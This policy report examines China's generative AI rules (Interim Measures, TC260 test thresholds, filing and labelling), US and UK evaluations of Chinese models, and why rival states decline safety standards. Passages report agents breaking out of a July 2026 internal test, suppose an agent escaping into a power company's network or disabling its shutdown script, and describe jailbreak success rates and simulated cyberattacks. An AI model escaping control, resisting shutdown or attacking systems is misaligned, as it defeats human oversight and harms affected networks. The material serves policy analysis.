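The main binding text is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), issued by seven Chinese central government agencies. It took effect on 15 August 2023 and covers anyone who offers the public in mainland China a service that generates text, images, audio or video, including through a programming interface. Such a service must uphold "core socialist values", avoid discrimination, and respect copyright and privacy. Providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice include ordinary chatbots, must also carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities.

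GB/T 45654-2025, a TC260 standard in effect since 1 November 2025, sets the limit on bad answers that the Interim Measures leave out. The standard isn't binding by itself, but its introduction says that it supports filing, testing and evaluation, so officials can judge a filing against it. A public chatbot can't lawfully launch without filing. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* describes an earlier draft similarly, as a supporting document that makes the Interim Measures more specific. Regulators can warn a provider that breaks the rules or order it to fix the problem, and can suspend the service if it refuses.

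DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, Baidu and MiniMax helped to write the test that developers have to pass, according to the official text, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published the English translation, says it is unclear how far regulators can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly.

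### A chatbot on its way to the public

Suppose a start-up in Hangzhou wants to train its own model and open a chatbot to everyone in China. Before training, it has to sample each source of data, reject any source with more than 5% illegal or harmful content, and check again after collecting the data. Before launch, it builds a list of at least 10,000 banned keywords and several banks of test questions, then runs the tests in the table. The 90% pass mark is one of the standard's main requirements, while the other marks come from an appendix of reference methods.

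| What the developer checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data of each type | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to questions about the listed risks | 1,000 questions by hand and 1,000 by software | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
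| Questions the model should answer | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

The last test requires a model to give acceptable answers to questions on subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and national heroes, so a developer can't pass with a model that refuses to discuss anything sensitive.

The start-up then files with the internet regulator, explaining where the model and its training data came from and how its safeguards work. Beijing's city government said in February 2026 that one-to-one guidance had cut the average filing time there to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). After launch, the company must display its filing number, remove illegal content, retrain the model to prevent repeats and report the content to the authorities. It must also repeat its own safety assessment after every important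 update.

A company that only builds an app on somebody else's filed model follows a lighter procedure, called registration, with the local regulator. Mondaq's *企业AI备案了吗？* explains that such a company may need a full filing if it fine-tunes the model heavily, but that no public rule sets a threshold. By the end of October 2026 China had 1,245 filed services and 955 registered apps, up from 1,112 and 731 two months earlier, according to ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados en el país* (2026).

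Foreign companies comply too. Apple and Samsung were among seven phone makers whose on-device AI services completed filing in July, as 天极网's *苹果华为三星等品牌7款手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案* reports.

### What the tests look for

The standard lists 31 risks. The first eight concern "core socialist values" and include inciting subversion, harming the national image, promoting terrorism and spreading false information. Nine more are types of discrimination. Five cover commercial wrongs such as stealing trade secrets, and seven cover harm to other people's rights, including their health and privacy. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medicine.

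The 31 risks do not explicitly include biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. A developer could put questions about weapons under terrorism or physical harm, and the main question bank has room for them. The bank must have at least 2,000 questions, with at least 50 for each of the first 17 risks and 20 for each of the other 14. These minimums add up to 1,130, so the developer can choose the topics of the other 870, which could all be political.

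A model can also reach the pass mark despite rare but serious failures. If 50 of the 1,000 sampled questions were requests for help with a weapon, a model could answer all 50, handle the rest perfectly, and pass with 95%. The test also covers only a model's answers, so it can't show whether an agent would disable its own shutdown script or break into a neighbouring system during a task.

TC260 knew about these dangers when it issued a list of risks without them. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) reports that a February 2024 forerunner of the standard told developers to pay close attention to long-term risks, and mentioned AI that copies itself, writes malware or helps to make biological or chemical weapons.

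### Labels on AI-generated content

The labelling standard, GB 45438-2025, has stronger legal force because it is mandatory. It took effect on 1 September 2025, together with the Labelling Measures it supports. The start-up's chatbot must visibly mark generated content, for example with a line saying that AI produced it. In a picture, the height of the label's characters must be at least 5% of the length of the shortest side. The file's metadata must also contain a hidden label that identifies the provider.

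The labelling rule has changed what developers do. According to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, China's main AI platforms introduced labels and published their methods once the Measures took effect, and more than 30 companies in Shanghai tested whether they could recognise one another's hidden labels. The EU and California impose similar duties, but TC260 published its first labelling guide in August 2023, a year before the EU AI Act became law, so foreign influence is hard to establish even where the rules match. Labels may help against fraud and fake news, but a correctly labelled answer can still contain instructions for an attack.

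### What falls outside the rules

The Interim Measures exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A laboratory can therefore train a model, test it as an agent and give it to its own staff without filing. The rules also exclude military systems and services sold only to foreigners. If a Chinese developer had an incident like OpenAI's in July 2026, in which agents broke out of an internal test, China's cybersecurity laws would cover the attack, but the filing rules would not have required anyone to examine the model beforehand.

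Open weights are a second gap. The China technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that releasing weights alone may not clearly count as providing a service to the public. The company running the service normally has to file, as when a Chinese company puts an unfiled open model into a public chatbot. Nobody in China has that duty when a company in Brazil downloads the same weights.

Beijing has recently started to check some of these releases to keep sensitive technology in China. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models and agents. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain exportable and promised simpler procedures for open-source releases. UDN's *DeepSeek和MiniMax 完成AI模型出海登記* reports that officials consulted leading companies beforehand and adopted several of their suggestions.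 A week after the proposal, state media reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration needed to release models openly and license them abroad, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*. Nothing reported so far suggests that the proposed controls include testing whether a model is dangerous.

The rules also don't require developers to admit independent evaluators during training, and neither does American law. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed placing such evaluators inside laboratories, with continuing access to models during development. Chinese regulators can demand that a company serving the public explain its training data and algorithms, which Zhao notes lets them look back at how it trained a model.

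### Agents and companions

TC260 issued a practice guide on the secure deployment and use of AI agents in July 2026. On 18 September it opened consultation on a second guide, about developing agents securely. Neither guide is mandatory, but a similar guide on labelling, issued in August 2023, led to binding rules within 19 months, and a February 2024 document on chatbot safety became a national standard within 14 months. If the agent guides follow the same path, Chinese companies could face firm requirements on agents by early 2028.

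Another TC260 guide, from September 2025, covers how chatbot providers should handle emergencies. Zhang and colleagues say it sorts incidents into four levels of severity and includes AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models. Political content features prominently in Mondaq's account of the reporting rule. For example, providers must immediately report serious breaches of socialist values in cases such as five occurrences in 24 hours or more than 10,000 users affected.

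The newest binding rule covers AI companions, services that imitate a human personality. Five agencies announced it in April 2026, and it took effect in July. *Personified interactive service providers are not allowed to provide user interaction data* (GMT8 Press, 2026) reports that providers must manage security from deployment to shutdown and can't pass users' conversations to third parties. China still has no general AI law, though its economic planning agency said in July that it was speeding up work on one, according to a digest from the law firm Merits & Tree.

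### How well regulators enforce the rules

Chinese regulators act against companies that ignore the filing system. In April 2026 the CAC began a campaign against AI abuses, and failure to file or register was among its first targets. According to Mondaq's article on filing, the first phase dealt with more than 14,000 AI products, including websites, apps and agents, and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal content. Those figures cover many offences, so they don't show how many products hadn't been filed.

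Companies that have filed often fall short as well. In December the public security ministry's cybersecurity bureau published results from its inspections of filed and registered services. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国公安部网安局* reports that over 60% of the companies inspected had problems with the source, labelling or use of training data. The bureau warned that filing is an entry procedure and does not prove that a service is safe. It also complained that most operators still concentrate on reducing wrong answers and neglect control over how outputs and data are used. That focus is to be expected, since the standard counts bad answers.

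The content rules seem to shape the models. NIST reports that CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found heavy censorship in Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in Chinese but relatively little in English, Spanish or Arabic. Chinese developers can evidently meet a demanding rule when access to their home market depends on it, and they limit its effect to the users it applies to.

### What CAISI found in Chinese models

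CAISI, which belongs to the government of a competing state, has tested several Chinese models for the abilities that the Chinese standard leaves out. In a Just Security article about a "test, standardize, restrict" policy towards Chinese AI, a former State Department official recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release. The results sat unpublished for months because Commerce Department leaders couldn't decide what to do. Political control over what CAISI publishes, and when, is probably a bigger worry than false results.

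CAISI's first published comparison, in 2025, tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* reports that the DeepSeek models were weaker on nearly all of them and much easier to hijack or jailbreak. Under one common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models did, a measure that serves the US government's interests more obviously than the security tests do.

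In 2026 CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had tested, but about eight months behind the American frontier (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). According to Digital Today, CAISI used nine benchmarks in five areas and found the model, released in April 2026, roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025.

In July, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) examined Moonshot's Kimi K3 in the most useful test for this subject. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used two exercises. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser and measures how far it gets toward turning each one into a working attack. "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack requires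 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | Most capable American models |
|---|---|---|
| Browser flaws turned into full control of the target, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Steps reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 17 on average | 28.5 on average |
| Complete network attacks, out of 10 attempts | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

Kimi K3 was well behind, but it still took over a small, poorly defended simulated network in one of ten attempts. The real danger is hard to judge from this test because the network had no defenders and the testers deliberately left a way through. Ten attempts are also too few to estimate the success rate precisely.

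Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. This result can't be compared directly with those of the American models, because the testers switched off those models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability. An American company can keep such safeguards on in its public service, but anyone who downloads open weights can remove them. Moonshot had released Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The two governments released their findings on 23 July and had no power to delay the weights' publication.

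CAISI's position matters less here than in the DeepSeek comparisons, because Britain shared the work and Carnegie Mellon University has made ExploitBench public. Moonshot or a Chinese institute could repeat the ExploitBench part.

### Whether Chinese developers test for dangerous capabilities

Siddiqui and other researchers compared more than 40 Chinese and American policy documents in their original languages and found that Chinese laboratories acknowledge testing for dangerous capabilities but have not systematically adopted it. Zhang and colleagues cite this finding in a study that first appeared in November 2025. They also cite a Concordia AI count in which only 3 of 13 Chinese developers (23%) had published the results of risk evaluations. Fewer still may have published results of tests for dangerous capabilities, since a risk evaluation need not cover weapons or cyberattacks.

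Nobody seems to have counted how many recent Chinese frontier releases came with dangerous-capability results, so this report uses the figure for developers instead. There is no matching count for American developers either. Anthropic and OpenAI publish such results with their main models, and Zhang and colleagues note that these include knowledge tests, multi-step tasks and studies of how much a model helps people. The companies at the American frontier are clearly more open, but the practice of two companies doesn't establish what the rest of the industry does.

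Three Chinese companies, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, eventually signed the Seoul commitments, and none has published the safety framework it promised. Five of the other 17 signatories also failed to publish theirs. Failure is more common among the Chinese signatories, but three companies make a very small sample.

Grades in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index also don't divide neatly by nationality. In December 2025 its outside reviewers gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Zhipu, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and the American companies Meta and xAI got grades in the D range. Zhipu and DeepSeek had received an F in July. The institute campaigns for stricter regulation, and its grades reward disclosure, so a company that tests in private will score badly.

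DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and offensive cyber skills without releasing the results. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government think tank, tested 15 code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family and rated two as high risk. One of its concerns was how often the models helped non-experts produce complete attack code. These tests and Shanghai AI Laboratory's show that Chinese institutions have the skills to do safety testing.

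Chinese acknowledgement of the problem has also grown stronger since 2025. In November 2026 the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* recommended testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, with thresholds set in advance, wherever the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. People from Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and MiniMax contributed to it, although it says it doesn't represent any institution's position. MiniMax had already promised much the same at Seoul. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent signed the December 2024 pledge, which commits them to testing before release but sets no thresholds.

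The finding therefore still holds for what Chinese developers publish, but it is less certain for what they do internally. It would start to change if DeepSeek or Alibaba published one well-documented set of test results with each major release. American practice could change too. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development, citing the difficulty of acting alone. But since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so American companies' safety practices no longer depend only on voluntary commitments.

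Zhang and colleagues propose that China do something similar through the filing system, by making approval depend on a frontier safety framework and on tests for catastrophic risks. Developers could run Shanghai AI Laboratory's existing tests, and regulators already know how to refuse a launch. The change would cover every frontier model offered to the Chinese public. To cover open weights, Beijing would need to add the same tests to export registration. Neither requirement would apply to a model that stayed inside its laboratory.

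## Why a rival state declines a standard

Chinese regulators could use their filing system to enforce a foreign safety standard, but they may not want to. A rival government may refuse a standard for four reasons. The standard may benefit companies from the countries that wrote it. The government may have had no say in writing it. Complying may expose secrets or make the country dependent on foreigners. And restraint may do the country more harm than good if its rival doesn't also hold back. Any of these can be a sincere objection or an excuse, and the United States has some of the same reasons to refuse.

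### An advantage for the authors' companies

The commercial argument against a foreign standard has four steps:

1. A safety standard requires particular tests, records and staff.
2. Companies that help write a standard usually propose what they already do.
3. Their foreign competitors therefore have to change more, and pay more, to comply.
4. A government should refuse a standard that puts its own companies at a disadvantage, unless the extra safety is worth more than the disadvantage.

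China could plausibly suspect that an AI safety standard favors American companies. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft helped found the Appia Foundation, which is writing criteria for checking AI systems, and no Chinese company did. With a compatibility standard, a government can at least estimate what its companies will pay in royalties. The advantage a safety standard gives foreign companies is harder to measure, which makes it easier to suspect.

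Suppose an American laboratory can meet a new testing requirement for $2 million because it already has the staff and software, while a Chinese one would have to spend $10 million. Part of that $8 million gap may exist because the standard requires a particular method. If the standard specified only which dangers a test must detect, the Chinese laboratory could adapt tests that Shanghai AI Laboratory has already developed, perhaps for $4 million, which would reduce the gap to $2 million.

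The third step also fails, at least at first, if the standard applies only above a high level of capability. American developers would reach that level first and carry the burden of complying alone. A suspicious Chinese official could reply that the Americans will have built their strongest models before the rule takes effect, and that the rule will then slow whoever comes next. No wording can fully remove this worry, but the standard could reduce it by requiring developers to keep testing and securing the powerful models they already have, so that the burden stays on the leaders too.

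### No voice in the drafting

A government that helps write a standard can remove the parts that would hurt it. Those who write the standard also usually control later revisions, which matters a lot in a field where TC260 rewrites its own framework every year. If Beijing accepted a standard that others control, it would be agreeing to future changes it can't yet see. It would also be publicly admitting that foreigners make rules for Chinese companies.

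China has accepted standards it had no part in writing. It copied Europe's limits on vehicle exhaust, and its drug regulator joined the international body for medicines 27 years after that body was founded. Both decisions brought clear benefits at home. Beijing also chose when to introduce each rule and later changed the car standard to suit itself. Having no say in a standard is probably a weaker reason to refuse it when a government keeps that freedom.

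China signed the Bletchley Declaration, a general statement about AI risks, after Britain invited it to a summit in November 2023. But the 2024 policy brief did not include China in the group of states it described as best suited to setting frontier thresholds. Adding China might produce looser thresholds, so governments may have to choose between a strict text that Beijing ignores and a weaker one that it helps to write.

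### Secrets and dependence

A strict standard needs inspectors to check compliance, and the inspectors need access. They may have to test a model before release, learn how its safeguards work, or visit the data centre where the developer trains it. Inspectors from a rival state could use what they learn to copy or attack the model. American officials would surely raise the same objection to Chinese inspectors at OpenAI.

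Rivals have sometimes accepted inspections anyway. The New START treaty let the United States and Russia each carry out up to 18 inspections a year at the other's nuclear weapons sites. It limited where inspectors could go and what they could count. But Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, during the war in Ukraine, so this kind of access can depend on the wider relationship between the two states.

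AI models can be tested in ways that limit what inspectors see. Chinese testers could examine Chinese models using a method both sides had agreed on, and foreign testers could repeat the tests on publicly available models. Secrecy is therefore a weak reason to decline a standard for models with published weights, but still a strong one for unreleased models and training methods.

A state may also decline a standard to avoid dependence. If a Chinese company needs a foreign certificate, testing service or supply of chips to stay in business, a foreign government can threaten to withdraw it. A choice of certifiers in several countries would reduce this risk, as would agreements to recognise each other's test results, which the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory has suggested. Neither would protect the supply of chips. Washington's order against two Anthropic models in June 2026 and its rule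 on rented computing power in November have strengthened the argument against such dependence.

### When restraint costs more than it returns

The last reason would apply even to a perfectly fair standard that exposed no secrets. Suppose the United States and China each decide whether to adopt a standard that slows their most dangerous AI work. The table shows what each would gain, in illustrative units.

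| | China adopts | China refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **United States adopts** | US 3, China 3 | US 0, China 4 |
| **United States refuses** | US 4, China 0 | US 1, China 1 |

If Beijing expects Washington to adopt the standard, its payoff is 3 if it adopts and 4 if it refuses. If it expects Washington to refuse, its payoff is 0 if it adopts and 1 if it refuses. Refusing is better by 1 either way. Washington faces the same choice, so both refuse and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by adopting. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma that Cihon saw in pollution limits.

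In these payoffs, each state that adopts the standard loses 1 and gives the other state 3. A state is therefore better off by 1 if it refuses, whether or not its rival adopts. In the coordination game, by contrast, a standard became more attractive when the rival used it too. A network effect would make adoption worthwhile here only if two adopters gained something worth more than 1 that a refuser couldn't have. Access to software tools through a shared protocol might qualify. A test for knowledge of biological weapons offers no such benefit, because everyone is safer when a model refuses to help terrorists, including people in countries that never adopted the test.

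Verification can make compliance the better choice if detected cheating has consequences. Suppose each state promises to comply until it catches the other cheating, after which both abandon the standard and get 1. If inspectors catch a cheat with probability d, cheating is worth 4 − 3d on average, while complying is worth 3, so complying is better when d exceeds one third. False alarms raise this threshold. If inspectors have a 10% chance of wrongly accusing a compliant state, complying is worth only 2.8 on average, and d must exceed 40%.

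These thresholds may be harder to reach than they look, because the calculation assumes that inspectors catch a cheater before it gains anything. If they find a secret model only after the developer has finished it, the cheater may keep most of its advantage.

Repeated dealing works in a similar way, because a state that cheats now loses future cooperation. Suppose the two states face the same choice in a series of rounds, and w is the probability after each round that another will follow. Each adopts the standard until the other refuses, and then refuses for good. A state that always adopts can expect a total of 3/(1 − w). One that refuses gets 4 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 4 + w/(1 − w). Adopting is better if w is greater than 1/3. Each state must still find out what the other did, though, and if neither expects the other to cooperate, both can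 keep refusing forever.

The answer also depends on how much a state gets by refusing while its rival holds back. If it gets 10 instead of 4, perhaps because it gains a lasting lead, w has to exceed 7/9, or about 78%. President Trump seems to see the contest this way. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes him as saying at a press conference on 20 November 2026 that "whoever wins SI wins". SI is short for "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI.

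### When an unsafe model harms its builder

The example so far assumes that one state's restraint benefits only its rival. That might be realistic for a Chinese model that criminals use against American companies. It is less realistic if the model escapes its developer's control and damages Chinese networks first. Suppose instead that two of the three units of benefit go to the state that shows restraint.

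| Outcome | All the benefit goes to the rival | Two-thirds of the benefit stays at home |
|---|---|---|
| Both adopt | 3 each | 3 each |
| One adopts alone | Adopter 0, refuser 4 | Adopter 2, refuser 2 |
| Neither adopts | 1 each | 1 each |

In the right-hand column, if its rival adopts the standard, a state gets 3 by adopting and 2 by refusing. If its rival refuses, it gets 2 by adopting and 1 by refusing. It does better by adopting in both cases, even without inspectors or promises from its rival. Adopting becomes the better choice once more than a third of the benefit goes to the state that adopts, because that share is worth more than the cost of 1.

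This is roughly how China came to limit vehicle exhaust. It also means that evidence of danger could influence governments more than diplomacy does, since they act on the harm they expect. If the incidents of summer 2026 have convinced Chinese officials that loss of control is more likely than they thought, they have more reason to accept burdensome tests, whatever the United States does.

The main weakness of this argument is that part of what a rival gains when a state holds back may be a commercial or military lead, which can never benefit the state that held back. If the lead accounts for two of the three units, that state can keep at most one, which only just offsets what it gives up. A government that believes it is in a race may therefore tolerate a lot of danger from its own models.

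### Drezner's rival standards

In the game, each state can only adopt or refuse a standard, but a large state can also write its own. *All Politics Is Global* (2007), by the political scientist Daniel Drezner, explains when this happens. Drezner defined great powers by the size of their home markets and at the time counted only the United States and the European Union. In his account, governments prefer international standards that require little change at home. When the great powers agree, most other countries follow. When they disagree and neither can make the other give way, each recruits allies, which produces what Drezner calls "rival standards", such as American and European rules on genetically modified food.

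China's market is now large enough to make it a great power by Drezner's definition. His theory therefore predicts rival AI standards wherever a common one would force either side to change a great deal. That makes a common standard on testing for dangerous capabilities less likely, since few Chinese developers publish such tests. If Chinese laboratories began running them routinely for their own reasons, a common standard would require little change from them and agreement would be easier.

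Rival standards can both improve safety. China and Europe could test car exhaust in different ways and both get cleaner air. Drezner also describes "sham standards", which governments agree to and then barely enforce. A Chinese standard that differed from a Western one but changed what developers did would be much better than a sham standard that both sides had signed.

### Slower development and an American lead

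In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave China an unusually clear reason to distrust a safety proposal. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* argued that developers might need to slow down if their models became more capable than safeguards could handle. The Indian Express reports that he combined this with measures to preserve America's lead, including blocking chip sales to China and preventing the theft of model weights. He also wanted to restrict unauthorised distillation, in which a developer uses another model's outputs to train its own.

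There is a serious argument for combining chip controls with a safety standard. In the restraint game, China's payoff is 4 if it continues development while the United States holds back. Chip controls might reduce that to 2.5, because Chinese developers would lack the computing power to take full advantage of American restraint. China would then do better by also adopting the standard, for a payoff of 3. American companies might also find it easier to slow down if they had a secure lead.

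The argument fails if the controls keep hurting China after it adopts the standard. If they cut China's gain from mutual adoption to 1.5, refusing is again the better choice. Washington could solve this by easing the controls once China complied, but it has no obvious reason to ease controls designed to preserve a lead.

On 14 September, China's Foreign Ministry answered a Reuters question about the calls for a slowdown and Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would threaten American security. Its spokesman said threat narratives, confrontation and vicious competition would only disrupt global AI governance. Poe Zhao, a China technology analyst, told The Indian Express that the ministry was responding to the framing and took no position on any particular way of slowing down. He expects Beijing to weigh both the safety benefits of any slowdown proposal and its effect on competition.

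The spokesman's answer is therefore weak evidence that China would refuse a slowdown. Nobody had asked Beijing how it would respond to the same proposal without the chip controls.

Chinese suspicion fits what American officials say openly. After Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States "must stay ahead", as Frudd reports. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* adds that he called the American laboratories' lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. In Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), Cui Fan, a professor of international trade in China, concluded that Washington seems to want to manage risks jointly with China while keeping its technological advantage.

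### Washington, Moscow and a proposed monitor

The United States has been at least as reluctant as China to accept international rules. In February 2025 it refused to sign the closing statement of the Paris AI summit, which China signed. That September, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the United Nations Security Council that Washington rejected attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Trump has since said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

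If Beijing takes these statements literally, its best move in the restraint game is to refuse, because a state that adopts alone gets 0. But Trump has left room for some kind of agreement. After the Shenzhen meeting, he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if they destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". He may prefer a bargain between two leaders to a body where the United States has one vote among many. If so, Washington is also making a version of the argument about voice.

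An initiative led by Finland and Norway seeks an international body to monitor AI. Such a body could provide the detection that the restraint game needs. Norway has relevant experience from its NORSAR institute, where scientists have used seismic stations to detect nuclear tests since the Cold War. But a training run does not send vibrations across borders as an underground explosion does, so AI monitors would need access to data centres or laboratories, which raises the argument about secrets again.

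Neither Finland nor Norway has a leading frontier developer, so they would not be judging their own companies. But both belong to NATO, so Beijing or Moscow may not consider them neutral. Washington's position is probably the bigger obstacle, since most frontier laboratories are American.

Russia would probably resist a monitor too. Its officials have argued that it should have an equal say in AI rules and should not depend on foreign AI. At the Security Council in July 2023, its delegate opposed supranational oversight of AI and any attempt by one country to apply its own rules in others. He wanted universal agreements to come from dialogue between equals. Later that year President Putin said Russia could not accept a foreign monopoly in AI and complained that Western models were biased against Russian culture.

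Russia's refusal matters less than China's for frontier development because the main Russian developers, Sberbank and Yandex, are well behind. Russia could still misuse open models from other countries. It is willing to discuss at least one dangerous technology with its rivals, since Putin agreed with Trump and Xi in Shenzhen to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks.

### What Washington and Beijing are writing together

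China has been more willing to discuss AI safety with the United States when both governments decide what goes into the text. The two governments held their first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In September 2026 they held the first one within their regular trade talks, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the summit in Washington later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The next meeting was due by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

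Most of the reasons for refusing a standard don't apply to the incident channel. Both governments helped create it, companies don't have to change their products, and neither side has to admit inspectors. The country that sends a warning can also benefit. Suppose an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and entered the network of a Chinese power company. Chinese officials might mistake this for an attack by the US government. A quick warning would help them stop the agent and could save Washington from retaliation. Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

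Zhao also considers incident reports a practical place to start, along with uncontrollable agents and misuse by criminals or other non-state groups. Bessent had named such agents and groups as subjects for the two governments to discuss. Zhao argues that wider cooperation will be harder because AI safety is so closely tied to competition over chips and advanced models.

But a government can keep quiet about an incident it finds embarrassing. Berkowitz notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The other side may also decline a call. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence ministry declined one from the American defence secretary.

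The plan to exchange testing practices matters more for Chinese AI development. In his speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". He also warned against "illusions" about their differences. He did not say that developers would have to run a test or delay a model that failed one.

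An exchange could still change practice. Chinese and American testers could each run ExploitBench, the public test of cyberattack skill, on the same open model and compare results to see whether they measured the same thing. Neither side would have to reveal secret questions or let anyone into a laboratory. If Chinese regulators came to trust the test, they could add it to the filing system. That would be a Chinese decision based partly on a foreign method, and it would meet the criteria of legal force and probably practice.

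The talks have produced few results so far. In Shenzhen, Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump spoke afterwards of "joint guardrails". Bessent announced an understanding that humans must stay involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA notes that no written statement after the talks included this understanding. Neither government appears to have published a shared testing method or a definition of a reportable incident.

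Frequent meetings should make cooperation easier, because each side has more to lose by breaking a promise. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and planned to meet again in Miami in December. Bessent called this frequency historic in Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). The two countries could also build trust on easier subjects first. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group suggests farm trade, since it is simpler to settle than disputes over AI and chips.

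But the relationship may not last long enough to support an AI standard. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", but his term ends in January 2029. Developers would need to keep testing their models long after that, and neither government can be sure the next American president will want the same bargain.

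## China's own international standards

A government that dislikes a foreign standard can try to write the international one itself, as China has openly done since October 2021, when the Communist Party and the State Council issued the National Standardization Development Outline. Exovera describes the Outline as the result of a years-long project called "China Standards 2035". The Outline urges Chinese experts to propose more work at ISO, IEC and the ITU. It also set a target of adopting more than 85% of applicable international standards as Chinese standards by 2025.

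### Who does the work in China

Officials have backed the Outline with several plans. In March 2024 the market regulator, SAMR, and 17 other bodies issued a two-year plan for carrying it out, *贯彻实施《国家标准化发展纲要》行动计划（2024—2025年）* (2024). For AI, the main document is MIIT's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), which calls for at least 50 new national and industry standards by 2026, and for Chinese participation in at least 20 international ones. Another plan, reported by TRT Global, aims to greatly increase China's influence on international standards by 2027.

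Exovera found that Chinese officials measure success mainly by counting the posts Chinese experts hold, the standards they lead and the Chinese standards that become international. Several levels of government pay organisations to work on standards, with the highest payments for international ones, so a company can profit from a proposal that nobody uses.

Companies and research institutes do most of the drafting. *China's Approach to AI Standardisation* (Zhu, 2024) calls the system "state-guided but enterprise-led". The state chooses priorities, sets up committees, and approves and publishes the standards. The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), which belongs to the industry ministry, runs the Chinese committee that mirrors SC 42. That committee had 602 company members in July 2025, according to SESEC's *Report on SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting 2025* (2025).

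### How a proposal reaches SC 42 or the ITU

China can submit proposals to SC 42 through the Standardization Administration of China (SAC), the country's member of ISO. In April 2024, SAC proposed a document on generative AI risks. The proposal form, *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2024), lists An Qing of Alibaba as project leader and January 2027 as the target publication date. SAC asked for a technical specification, a type of document that ISO and IEC use for subjects still changing quickly and may later turn into a full standard.

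By October the committee itself was listed as the proposer on the ballot form, with An still as leader (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2024). National bodies had until 22 January 2025 to vote. They must have approved the proposal, since drafting was under way by the end of 2025.

A project leader organises the draft and suggests how to answer comments. This gives the leader real influence over the draft's structure and wording, but the members vote on the result. ANSI, an American organisation, runs SC 42's secretariat.

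Proposals face less resistance at the ITU because its study groups usually accept new work by consensus, so a proposal can succeed because nobody cares enough to oppose it. Exovera says China built its large presence there by taking such uncontested openings.

### What the 78 standards are

China's market regulator announced on 24 November 2026 that the country had led the development of 78 international AI standards. According to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026), 29 are general and cover subjects such as data governance, human-computer interaction, security and trustworthiness. The other 49 are for particular sectors, including smart cities and manufacturing.

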